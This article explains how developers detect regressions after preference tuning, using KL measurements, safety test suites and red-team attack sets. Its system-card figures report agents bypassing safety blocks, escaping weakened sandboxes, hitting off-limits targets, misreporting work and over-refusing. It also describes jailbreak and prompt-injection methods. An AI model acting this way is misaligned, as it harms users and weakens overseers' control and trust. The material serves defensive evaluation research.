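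In one simple experiment, OLMo-1B was trained on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. This happened because of how a model scores words. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, has another such list for each word in its vocabulary, and scores a word by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A DPO update moves the text's list in the direction given by the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's list. The features that the two words share cancel out in the subtraction, and any other word whose list lies in that direction also gains.

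In an invented example, each word has two features, its negativity and how common it is in conversation. "No" is at (1, 1), "Never" at (2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which means less negative and more common. A step in this direction changes the score of "No" by 0, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. If their probabilities were 90%, 5% and 5% before the step, they are 71%, 0.5% and 29% after it. The step reduces the loss by making "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it also makes "Yes" almost six times as likely. The KL on this prompt is only 0.32 nats.

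The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. For each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labeled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses of the same type. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was training the model to make one refusal more likely and a similar one less likely.

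| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out ones. The models were not also being trained to be helpful, so that cannot explain the drop. By the lower bound, Llama's drop in refusals requires an average KL of only 0.37 nats per response on the training prompts, or 0.004 nats overall if those prompts were 1% of a larger set.

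The researchers could predict which pairs would cause the damage by measuring how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less.

### When KL does predict lost abilities

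There is also evidence that KL can warn of changes on prompts where it wasn't measured. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning caused more forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, than reinforcement learning did at the same performance on the new task. KL from the starting model largely accounted for the difference, even though it was measured only on prompts from the new task.

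Their main experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of training settings. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, instruction following and programming. To test many possible predictors of forgetting, they also trained a simple network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognize items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. A quadratic curve in forward KL explained 96% of the variation in how much this network forgot about clothing. Reverse KL explained 93%, and the total change in the network's weights explained 34%. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%. Lambert quotes the 96% figure as evidence across several kinds of training, but it comes from the small network.

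An intervention gives stronger evidence than the correlation alone. For the digit task, the researchers calculated which correct labels would require the smallest KL, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They argue that reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting because it reweights responses the model already gives. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, getting it to always solve the problem requires a KL of at least log 4, or 1.39 nats. Keeping only the model's own correct answers, in their existing proportions, reaches that minimum.

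Later studies found a weaker and less consistent relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to 27% of the variation. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset but often negative on another, though each figure came from only six runs. *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that KL per token was almost unrelated to changes in earlier abilities, with a rank correlation of −0.19. Total KL per response did better, at −0.48. (The signs are negative because more KL went with lower accuracy.)

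Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that KL on new-task prompts can stand in for forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. When they trained models that handle images and text on a series of recent tasks, reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. GRPO's KL penalty, which applies to the current task's prompts, didn't prevent it and slowed learning. They also prove a bound for KL on the old tasks' prompts. If each answer is either right or wrong, accuracy on an old task can change by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the total forward KL on that task. A KL of 0.08 nats therefore limits the loss to 20 percentage points, but at 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which allows any loss.

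The largest losses may occur on tasks that partly resemble the training data. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a better-informed copy of themselves. Performance mostly improved on tasks very similar to or very different from the training data, and fell most on tasks in between. After training on mathematics, for example, accuracy on GPQA's science questions fell from 62.9% to 58.7%.

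On this evidence, a rising KL on the training prompts is a reason to test for lost abilities, but the tests are still worth running when KL is low. The link between KL and lost abilities is less certain to hold for safeguards, because none of the six benchmarks in *RL's Razor* measures refusal. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried only one preference-tuning method, a relative of DPO called SimPO, and they trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to chemistry questions rather than on judgements about helpfulness or harm.

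### Large but harmless changes

Changes in format can produce a much larger KL than harmful changes do. If the reference policy opens 1% of its responses with a heading and the tuned policy opens all of them with one, the average KL is at least 4.6 nats. That is more than 150 times the minimum average KL needed for harmful compliance to rise from 0.1% to 50% on 1% of prompts.

Harmless changes can also produce a large KL in real training runs. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. The words that gained the most probability were the same answer in lower case or with a space in front. This shift requires a KL of at least 4.3 nats on the prompt, although the meaning didn't change. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, part of the silent teacher's 20 nats also came from switching from double to single line spacing.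 A tight limit on average KL may therefore block harmless changes in style while still allowing harmful changes.

### Where to measure

More detailed measurements can reveal changes that don't show up in the average. Each starts by sampling responses and scoring them under both models.

| Measurement | What it can expose | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| KL by prompt category | A change confined to one kind of request | Category labels, and a few hundred responses per category |
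| KL by token position | A change at the opening or at a decision point | Storing token-level values and checking more plots |
| Upper quantiles of KL across prompts | Affected prompts outside any chosen category | Several responses to every prompt |
| KL on red-team prompts | A change in how the model handles known attacks | Scoring responses that the attack tests already produce |

Categories should cover the training tasks, tasks that partly resemble them, and sensitive requests. With 200 responses per category and a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error is 0.21 nats, so a rise of 2.76 nats on harmful requests would be obvious. But a rise in compliance from 0.1% to 5% can add as little as 0.15 nats, which would probably go unnoticed. A grader reading the same 200 responses would find about ten harmful ones. Reverse KL gives little weight to behaviour that has disappeared, so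 it is worth tracking forward KL as well, as *ARMOR* (2026) does. This requires a set of responses from the reference policy, which a team can generate once and reuse.

Measuring KL by position on the policy's own responses shows where its current behaviour has changed, while measuring it on fixed harmful answers, like those Qi and colleagues used, shows whether the safeguard extends beyond the opening. The sets can be fairly small. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) analysed the differences between a teacher and its student on the first 512 tokens of 500 responses to harmful prompts, half of them plain requests and half adversarial. *SAVeR²* (2026) plots separate curves by position for safety prompts and general prompts.

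Upper quantiles are harder to interpret because some prompts will have high estimates by chance. Suppose a team samples eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the same standard deviation of 3 nats, each prompt's estimate has a standard error of 1.06 nats. Even if every prompt has the same true KL, the ten highest estimates will average about 2.8 nats above the mean, as much as the rise to 50% compliance would add. The team should sample new responses to the highest-scoring prompts. Estimates that were high by chance will fall, and the team can see what changed by reading the responses to prompts whose estimates stay high.

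The context for KL on red-team prompts should include whatever the attack adds to the conversation, but the measurement has to cover only text that the policy wrote. If an attack supplies the opening of a harmful answer, the measurement has to exclude that opening.

None of these measurements shows whether a change is good or bad. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model to recover after a harmful opening, its KL from the pretrained model rose on the later tokens of harmful answers, and the success rate of the five-token attack fell from 42% to 3%. A reading of 0.69 nats on a set of red-team prompts could mean that compliance has fallen from 50% to 0.1% or risen from 0.1% to about 16%. Finding out which requires grading the responses, which is the purpose of behavioural test sets.

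## Which tests belong in a regression suite?

Behavioural tests reveal only the problems their prompts trigger, so a regression suite needs tests for each kind of failure. System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, are the best public record of what developers test. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

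| Failure | Test item | Metric | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost abilities | A question with a known answer or a scoring rubric | Accuracy or rubric score | HealthBench Professional, on clinicians' uses of AI (OpenAI) |
| Harmful compliance | A request that breaks the usage policy | Share of responses that give no harmful help | Requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages (Anthropic) |
| Over-refusal | A legitimate request on a sensitive subject | Share refused | Benign requests in the same areas and languages (Anthropic) |
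| Weakness to known attacks | A harmful request inside a saved adversarial prompt | Attack success rate | A fixed set on biology, violence and cybersecurity (OpenAI) |
| Sycophancy and dishonesty | A task that tempts the model to say something false | Share of misleading responses | A task that needs a search tool that isn't available (OpenAI) |
| Unsafe actions by agents | A simulated job with a safe route and unsafe shortcuts | Share of runs with a harmful action | Work in simulated email, sales and messaging software (OpenAI) |

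### Abilities and honesty

Ability tests should include skills that the preference data barely covers, since tuning does least to preserve them. They should also check that a model that has become more cautious still answers the questions it can. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering tests this with pairs of questions. For example, one version asks which of two people was forgetful when the text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". The other adds a sentence that settles it. A model that always answered "unknown" would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports 100% accuracy on the unanswerable questions, up from 99.7% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but 84.6% on the answerable ones, down from 90.9%.

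Preference tuning often changes response length, which can distort rubric scores because a longer response has more chances to earn points. OpenAI adjusts for this on HealthBench, a general test of health advice, by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding points at the same rate below that. GPT-5.5 averaged 2,313 characters and scored 58.4 before the adjustment. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1,764 characters and scored 55.6, which looks like a regression. The adjusted scores are 56.5 for GPT-5.5 and 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A suite should record both the raw and adjusted scores, since some of the extra length may have been useful.

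Honesty tests put the model in a position where a false report would make its work look better. The search test makes the search tool unavailable and measures how often the model's final message fails to mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's failure rate was about ten times that of its successor, Astra. A similar test measures how often reports on coding work contain false claims, such as saying that a check was run when it wasn't. Sol's rate on that test was about four times Astra's.

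Pressure to be dishonest can also come from instructions. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest than recent Claude models when the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model, called for it to assert claims it knew to be false. It complied more often when it judged the claim fairly harmless.

One way to test for sycophancy is to ask the model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong answer from the user, and count how often the model abandons a correct answer. The user's answer should be right in some cases, because otherwise a model that always disagreed with the user would pass.

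### Scoring harmful and benign requests together

OpenAI's metric for harmful requests is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions are within the company's safety policies. Refusals count as safe, and so do responses that help with only the legitimate part of a request. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 giving a partial response of this kind when a user asked for a scene in a novel that included a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote the scene but left out the script of the call, which would have worked just as well outside the novel.

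A model can score well on this metric, as on attack success rate, by refusing everything, so OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones in a "Safety Pareto chart". Each model is a point, and a model that refuses everything would be in the opposite corner from one that complies with everything. If tuning only makes a model more cautious, its point moves towards the refusing corner. OpenAI reports that Astra is a Pareto improvement over both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, meaning that it raises at least one score without lowering the other. OpenAI also looks for excessive or judgmental caveats, which a count of refusals would miss.

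Anthropic's test of Claude as a coding agent has 61 malicious requests and 61 that are benign or dual-use (usable for attack or defence). Anthropic ran each request ten times.

| Model | Dual-use and benign requests completed | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Opus 5 | 99.7% | 83.6% |

Mythos 5 is a Pareto improvement on Sonnet 5, since it refused as many malicious requests and completed more of the others. Mythos 5.1 refused 6.7 points more of the malicious requests than Opus 5 but completed 1.3 points fewer of the others, so which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error causes. Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Mythos 5 on both scores, but the gaps are only two to four runs out of 610 and could easily be chance.

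Averaging the two scores would hide these differences, and a model that refused everything would still get 50%. A separate limit on how far each score may fall is safer. The benign requests also have to resemble the harmful ones in subject and wording, because a model that refuses any message mentioning poison would do well on a benign set of cooking and travel questions.

Changing the system prompt can, without any training, shift a model's trade-off between handling harmful requests safely and answering benign ones. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused no benign ones. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its own website, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of benign ones. Two checkpoints are therefore comparable only if they run with the same system prompt. OpenAI runs its safety tests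 without outside safeguards such as classifiers, which could block a harmful response and hide a regression in the model itself.

### Breaking down the totals

Mythos Preview's harmless response rate was 97.84%, down from 99.27% for Opus 4.6, while its over-refusal rate fell from 0.71% to 0.06%. Anthropic traced almost the entire drop in harmless responses to requests about illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately to more than 25% of these, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. This gap of more than 20 points lowered the total by only 1.4 points because the category makes up no more than about 7% of the prompts, so the totals alone suggest that the model became slightly more permissive across the board.

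Anthropic had just added this category. The two models scored almost the same, at 99.14% and 99.19%, on a harder set of prompts that excluded it, so the older categories would probably not have revealed the problem. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 on the new category, which made it possible to tell whether the lower total came from a worse model or a harder test.

An overall improvement can be just as uneven. Mythos Preview refused hardly any ordinary benign requests, but it refused 13.5% of prompts in a separate test of political even-handedness, up from 4.0% for Opus 4.6. The refusals were about equally common across political positions, so a bias score alone would not have shown the increase.

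Long conversations need their own scores too. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both responded harmlessly to more than 99% of single messages about suicide and self-harm, but Opus 4.6 handled only 64% of longer conversations on the subject appropriately, compared with 94% for Mythos Preview. It also helps to score each language separately, since Opus 4.6 refused 0.39% of benign requests in English but 1.11% in Hindi.

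The problem with illegal substances remained in September. Anthropic reports that, without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was almost two points lower than Opus 5's, and that most of the gap came from this category. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained how to make the injection safer. Many of the failed responses actively discouraged drug use, and Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative.

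Grading rules therefore affect what counts as a regression. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reviewed the system card for the next versions, which Anthropic announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). He saw "noticeable slippage" on some harmlessness metrics but suspected that the model was often right and the rubric wrong. Reading the failed responses is the only way to settle such a dispute. If reviewers decide that advice on safer injection is acceptable, the team should change the rubric and regrade the older model's responses as well.

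### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed attack set is a set of saved adversarial prompts that a team runs unchanged on every checkpoint. It takes few resources to run, is repeatable, and shows whether a defence against a known attack still works. Its main weakness is that the attacks were designed to beat older models. OpenAI had attacker models write its fixed set against past GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. To check that Astra could resist more than the attacks used in its training, the company took half the prompts from a held-out attacker, which had supplied no training data.

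Anthropic had a similar problem with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Professional red-teamers developed attacks on Opus 4.6 acting as a browser agent and succeeded at least once in 80% of 148 test environments. The same attacks worked on Mythos Preview in only one environment. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview resists those attacks, but Anthropic warns that the model may have its own weaknesses that they don't expose.

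An adaptive attacker reads the model's responses and changes its approach, so it can look for new weaknesses in each checkpoint. Its results need to state the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 87% for 200. A model that resists 99% of attacks may therefore offer little protection against someone who keeps trying. For this reason, OpenAI counts its model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, and plots the success rate against n.

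The formula can't replace the measurement, because real attempts are not independent. In Anthropic's test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, single attacks on Mythos Preview with extended thinking succeeded 0.43% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in 200 attempts for 58% of scenarios, but the actual figure was 21% (three of 14). This is probably because a few scenarios were much easier to attack than the rest. In the extreme case, an average success rate of 1% could come from an attack that always works in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others, so more attempts would break no further scenarios. An attacker that learns from its failures has the opposite effect, because its later attempts are more likely to succeed.

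Results also depend heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attackers, ran an older version and a stronger version of one attacker on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The figures are for models with thinking turned on and no extra protection against prompt injection.

| Model | Successful attempts, older attacker | Successful attempts, stronger attacker |
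|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |

Opus 5 looked more robust against the older attacker but less robust against the stronger one. Anthropic considers the stronger test much harsher than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained that attacker on the same scenarios it then attacked. A team can run the same version of an attacker on the old and new models, and add a stronger version when that attacker rarely succeeds.

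In the Fable 5.1 tests, when a safety classifier blocked a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response in the older attacker's test and about 64% in the stronger attacker's test. In every successful attack recorded against Fable 5.1, the response came from Opus 4.8. A regression suite should therefore log which model produced each response.

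### Tests of agents

Tests of agents have to grade actions as well as the final message, since an agent can delete the wrong files and then write a polite summary. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, instructions are ambiguous and permissions are complicated, but every task has a safe way to finish. The model Sol caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of runs, compared with 3.4% for the model Astra. When the models were also given a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. The policy removed much of the gap between the models, so a suite that always included it would have understated how much they differ without it.

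A good result on one agent test may not carry over to a similar one. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target that was off limits. Sol attacked the off-limits target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A suite needs several agent tests that vary the temptation and the wording of the rules.

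The suite should include some tasks that the agent can't finish without breaking the rules, to test whether it stops. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine the agent, that was deliberately weakened. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. However, Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than earlier models that it was being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

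An agent that does nothing is never unsafe, so these tests also need to score completed work. The suite should include both the impossible tasks and similar ones that the agent can finish legitimately.

### When to run each part

Laboratories document some testing before a model is finished. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points in training, although most results in its system cards come from the final snapshot. It held its first 24-hour alignment review before making an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to staff. OpenAI requires Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before internal use, and then restricts access for a period. It also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and has measured, at different stages of training, how often Astra's good behaviour seemed to depend on reasoning about oversight.

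These accounts give little detail about how often each test runs. The following schedule is a proposal based on cost.

| When | Tests | Size and grading |
|---|---|---|
| Every few hundred updates | Short ability questions, harmful and benign requests, known attacks, honesty items | A few hundred single messages, graded automatically |
| Selected checkpoints | Full sets by category and language, long conversations, fixed attacks, simulated agent tasks | Thousands of responses, with people reading a sample of the failures |
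| Candidates for release | The whole suite, adaptive attackers, human red teaming | Several days, with outside testers if possible |

The frequent set is meant to catch large, sudden changes. With 12 harmful and 12 benign requests in each of 16 policy areas, it would contain 384 prompts. A policy area with a 25% failure rate would produce about three failures in 12 harmful requests, while one with a 5% rate would usually produce one or none. The team would not notice a rise from 1% to 3% until it ran the full set.

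The selected checkpoints should include the last one in each tuning round, the one with the highest held-out reward, and those just before and after a KL alarm. A cluster of failures in the frequent set is also a reason to run the fuller tests early.

Adaptive attacks and human testing take too much computation or labor to run often. Forty scenarios with 200 attempts each require 8,000 agent runs for every model and setting. In one round of human testing on Fable 5.1's safeguards, the outside firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests.

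Every run should use the same system prompt, reasoning settings, sampling temperature and grader. Gray Swan found that some Claude results labelled "without thinking" came from runs with thinking turned on, because a default setting had changed. Saving the full configuration with each result makes such errors easier to find and correct.

A checkpoint should pass the most important agent tests before it gets access to a company's code or internal systems, which can happen before there is a release candidate. Anthropic's staff, for example, began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company published the model's system card.

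## How is a red-team suite kept useful from one training round to the next?

A red-team suite becomes less informative as training continues. If developers train on its attacks, a good score may show only that the model has memorized them. As models improve, they may pass so many tests that the scores no longer distinguish between them, while new weaknesses appear that the old attacks miss. The practice of saving attacks for reuse goes back at least to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), and other researchers have since used its attacks as a benchmark.

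### The life of a finding

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained. In one harmless attack from the project, the system prompt bans the word "applesauce", and a later message with less authority contains a short C program that would print the word from numerical character codes. If the model reports what the program prints, it breaks the rule.

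The team first repeats the attack to confirm it. If the attack works 10% of the time, 20 attempts will all fail about 12% of the time, so a few failed repeats don't disprove the finding. Someone should also read the response, because automated attackers learn to exploit mistakes in the test. In another of Wallace and colleagues' examples, the rules banned Unicode symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, so the checking program would have counted a reasonable reply as a violation.

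The team then stores everything needed to run the attack again. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, list what the company commonly asks outside testers to record: the prompt and response or the whole conversation, the type of problem, a risk level, and the reasons for that level. An invented record for the applesauce attack adds a few fields that later reruns need:

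| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Full system prompt, the program and the response |
| Model and settings | Checkpoint 14, temperature 1, reasoning on |
| Rule broken | Word ban, version 2 |
| Severity | Low, because the word itself is harmless |
| Success rate | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Attack family | Forbidden text hidden in code |
| Use | Test only |

Recording the version of the rule matters because policies change. Before testing Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic reorganized its child-safety tests to match an updated internal policy. If a record contains only the word "failed", a later team can't tell whether the response would still break the rules.

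The next step is to remove duplicates. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures the variety of its attacks with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. A team can use the same measure to find near-copies. But similar texts don't always use the same trick. A Python program that prints "applesauce" is the same attack as a C program that prints it, while a C program that prints "hello" is no attack. A person therefore needs to check which attacks belong to the same family.

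The team also writes variants to find out whether a fix covers the trick or only one wording of it. Variants of the applesauce attack could change the banned word, the programming language or the language of the conversation. Ahmad and colleagues describe a mixed approach in which people write the first prompts and a model generates more from them. The variants should include harmless versions, such as a request for a program that prints an allowed word, to catch over-refusal.

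Finally, the team decides whether to retrain the model on the finding or respond in another way. In an update on its work with the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI reports that it triaged more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the institute. Some led to changes in the product's engineering, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of its classifiers. If the team wants to train the model on the finding, it has to decide whether it can still use the finding as a test.

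### Training data or test?

Successful attacks are valuable both as training data and as tests because they show exactly where the model fails, but the two uses are easily mixed. In its work with the UK institute, for example, OpenAI used the same set of jailbreaks both to improve its monitoring system and to measure it. A better score on that set shows that the known jailbreaks now work less often, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

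Splitting the prompts at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every attack has five variants and the team puts a random 20% of all prompts in the test set. The other four variants of a test prompt all land in the test set only about 0.16% of the time, so nearly every test prompt has a near-copy in the training data.

Splitting the attacks by family keeps near-copies of the training attacks out of the test set. For example, all the attacks that hide forbidden text in code would go into the test set, while the model trains on attacks that use translation or role play. A good test score then suggests that the model has learned something more general than the individual tricks.

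Wallace and colleagues combined several such splits when they tested GPT-5.6 against prompt injection. They trained on the weaker half of one collection of attacks and tested on the stronger half. This shows whether resistance extends to harder attacks, although both halves can contain attacks of the same kind. They also kept one dataset from each domain, such as web search, out of training, along with all agentic coding data. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these held-out sets. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the model failed on only 0.05% of the automated attacker's direct prompt injections, in which the attack comes from the user. The attacks differ in kind, and labeling errors in the tests keep some scores below 100%, but the gap shows how much a headline figure depends on which attacks the developer held out.

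A family split leaves the model untrained on the held-out weakness, which is acceptable for the applesauce attack but not for one that extracts dangerous instructions. A team can train on a severe finding and move its prompts to a separate set of known attacks. The team uses that set to check whether later training has undone the fix, which includes checking whether the model still remembers what it learned from those prompts. The team then needs new attacks to test for generalization.

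Held-out attackers can supply prompts for the suite. One supplied half the prompts in each area of the fixed jailbreak set that OpenAI used on Astra. Separate scores for the two halves are more useful than an average. If a model refused 99% of the prompts from familiar attackers and 81% of those from the held-out one, the average of 90% would not show the difference.

Two attackers may still have similar habits if the same company built them from related models, so outside attackers provide a stricter check. OpenAI reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in material such as web pages, rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18. On 1,810 attacks from the outside firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a factor of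 about three. The comparison is rough because the two measures count attempts differently, but it fits the possibility that some of the improvement was specific to OpenAI's own attacker.

Another remedy is to write the test after training has finished. In one such test, OpenAI measured whether an agent tried to get around a block when a second model had just stopped its action as unsafe. Sol did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, agents met barriers such as access errors, and Sol tried to work around them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra can't have memorized either test, although its training penalized unauthorized actions in other tasks.

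A private set protects against a different leak, in which test questions reach the training data through the public internet. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company was concerned about contamination, so it built an internal version from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026.

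Even a private set becomes less reliable if a team keeps using it to choose between checkpoints. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 90%, and the team tests each on 200 prompts. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 94% on average by luck alone. The team can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint with one set and saving another to test the release candidate.

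### Old attacks on new models

A model that resists old attacks may still be less safe than its predecessor. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models, with 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters. An evolutionary search mutated and combined attack prompts against each model, keeping the most successful prompt for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran the search three times per model, then replayed each resulting set of prompts on the other three models.

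In the study's November 2026 version, an attack counts as successful only if a judge model labels the response both non-refusing and harmful. The table gives the success rates for attacks developed against each model and for 400 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

| Model | Attacks developed against it | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% | 5.2% |
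| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation and Gemma 4 the least. The first two generations were too close to rank. Attacks replayed on a different generation succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time.

Gemma 3 was probably less safe than Gemma 2, since new attacks succeeded against it 33.7% of the time, while Gemma 2's own collection succeeded against Gemma 2 19.0% of the time. A team that tested Gemma 3 only by replaying attacks from other generations would have measured a success rate between 4.5% and 6.7%, and might have concluded that the new model was much safer.

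A fixed set can detect a regression if nobody tuned its prompts to an older model. In Mitra's study, plain requests succeeded about 21 times out of 400 on Gemma 2 and about 45 times on Gemma 3. These results suggest that static benchmarks could have detected this decline in safety, although Mitra argues that they would have missed it entirely.

The models' weak points also changed between generations. Attacks involving cybercrime succeeded 83.3% of the time on Gemma 3 but 1.9% on Gemma 4. The success rate of misinformation attacks fell much less, from 79.6% to 52.8%. A suite made up mostly of attacks from Gemma 3's worst category would have tested Gemma 4 mainly where it was strong.

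Every search against Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but with only three searches per model, no difference could reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models also differ in size and architecture, so the study can't show why Gemma 3 did worse. A larger judge model confirmed only 34 of the 46 responses that the original judge had labeled harmful.

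The definition of success also had a large effect on the measured success rate. The first version of the study counted every non-refusal as a success, and by that measure replayed attacks worked on Gemma 3 about 45% of the time. Most of those responses were relevant to the request but not harmful. A team using that measure would have concluded that old attacks carry over well to new models.

### Attackers that learn alongside the model

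If old attacks stop working, a team needs a regular supply of new ones. People are slow to write them, so researchers have begun training attacker models together with the models they attack.

Diao and colleagues started with two copies of Llama-3-8B, a model with no additional safety training. They trained one to write attacks and the other, the target, to follow instructions. In each round, the attacker wrote five attacks for each of 5,000 seed prompts, and the target answered every attack five times. A classifier labeled the 125,000 answers as safe or unsafe. The researchers then trained both models with DPO on a selection of the results, so that the attacker learned to prefer successful attacks to failed ones and the target learned to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones.

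After three rounds, the researchers tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
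| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Three rounds of safety training reduced the newest attacker's success rate only from 95.2% to 74.0%. The final target had never trained on that attacker's attacks. The success rate fell much further with the original attacker, from 54.9% to 3.1%, and on the project's fixed test set, from 62.2% to 7.0%. Judged by those two results alone, the problem would look almost solved.

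The target's rate of mistaken refusals on 300 harmless prompts written in the style of attacks fell over the rounds, so it did not become safer simply by refusing more. Repeated rounds also worked better than training the original target once on all the data, which left the attack success rate on the fixed test set at 26.8%. However, a classifier decided which attacks counted as successes during training, so the attacker may have learned partly to fool it.

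An attacker trained against one opponent can become too specialized. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) argues that attackers and defenders trained in isolation overfit to each other's flaws. Its method trains a single model to play both roles in turn, so the attacker and defender both keep changing.

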